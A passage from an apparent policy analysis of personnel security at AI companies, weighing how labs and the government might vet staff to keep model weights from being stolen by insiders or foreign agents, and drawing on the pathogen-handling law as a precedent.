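Many of these proposals limit access instead of judging people. A locked building keeps out American and Chinese accountants equally, so it raises few problems under employment law, but it does nothing about the risk from people who work inside.

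In the filing for its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said it expects more attempts by people "seeking employment under false identities". A list of disqualifiers would not stop them by itself, because employers first have to check that people are who they claim to be. Fingerprints help only if the person's prints are already on file under another name. The company also warned that foreign governments and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which a check at hiring can't detect.

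The companies publish little about which facts would disqualify someone or how an employee could contest a decision. An employee who loses access to model weights may be able to complain only to her manager. The newspaper relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans, and the companies have good reason to look secure.

Most proposals also concentrate on engineers, though spies may target executives. An executive who had an affair with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset would not, on that basis alone, fall into any of the nine restricted-person categories used for pathogens. A review of foreign contacts would at least cover such a relationship, but a company that reviewed only people with technical access to the weights might leave out an executive who can order someone else to grant access.

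### Whether companies should decide at all

A company loses money if its weights are stolen, so it has a reason to vet staff carefully. But if the thief uses the model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients bear most of the harm, so the company may spend less on prevention than the public would want. RAND, a research organization, studied security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries and found that overseers had created them because they believed market forces alone were insufficient. This finding explains the overseers' reasons but doesn't show how well the rules worked.

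The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a national programme to bring AI companies up to Security Level 5, a standard meant to withstand the most capable foreign governments. Personnel security is one of its main parts, alongside hardware, software and facilities. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the federal government must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision.

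The pathogen programme is a precedent for applying that principle to staff, because the government decides who may handle Ebola virus even at a private company.

The best argument against letting the government vet AI staff is its conduct in 2026. The Commerce Department cut off Anthropic's foreign staff without publishing its evidence, and a Pentagon official treated Chinese employees as a greater risk at a company he was quarrelling with than at its competitors. Officials with a permanent power to decide who can access model weights could treat individuals the same way. Supporters can answer that both actions relied on broad powers with few procedural limits. A statute like the pathogen law would require officials to apply defined categories, notify anyone they refuse and respond to appeals. NSPM-11 requires none of these.
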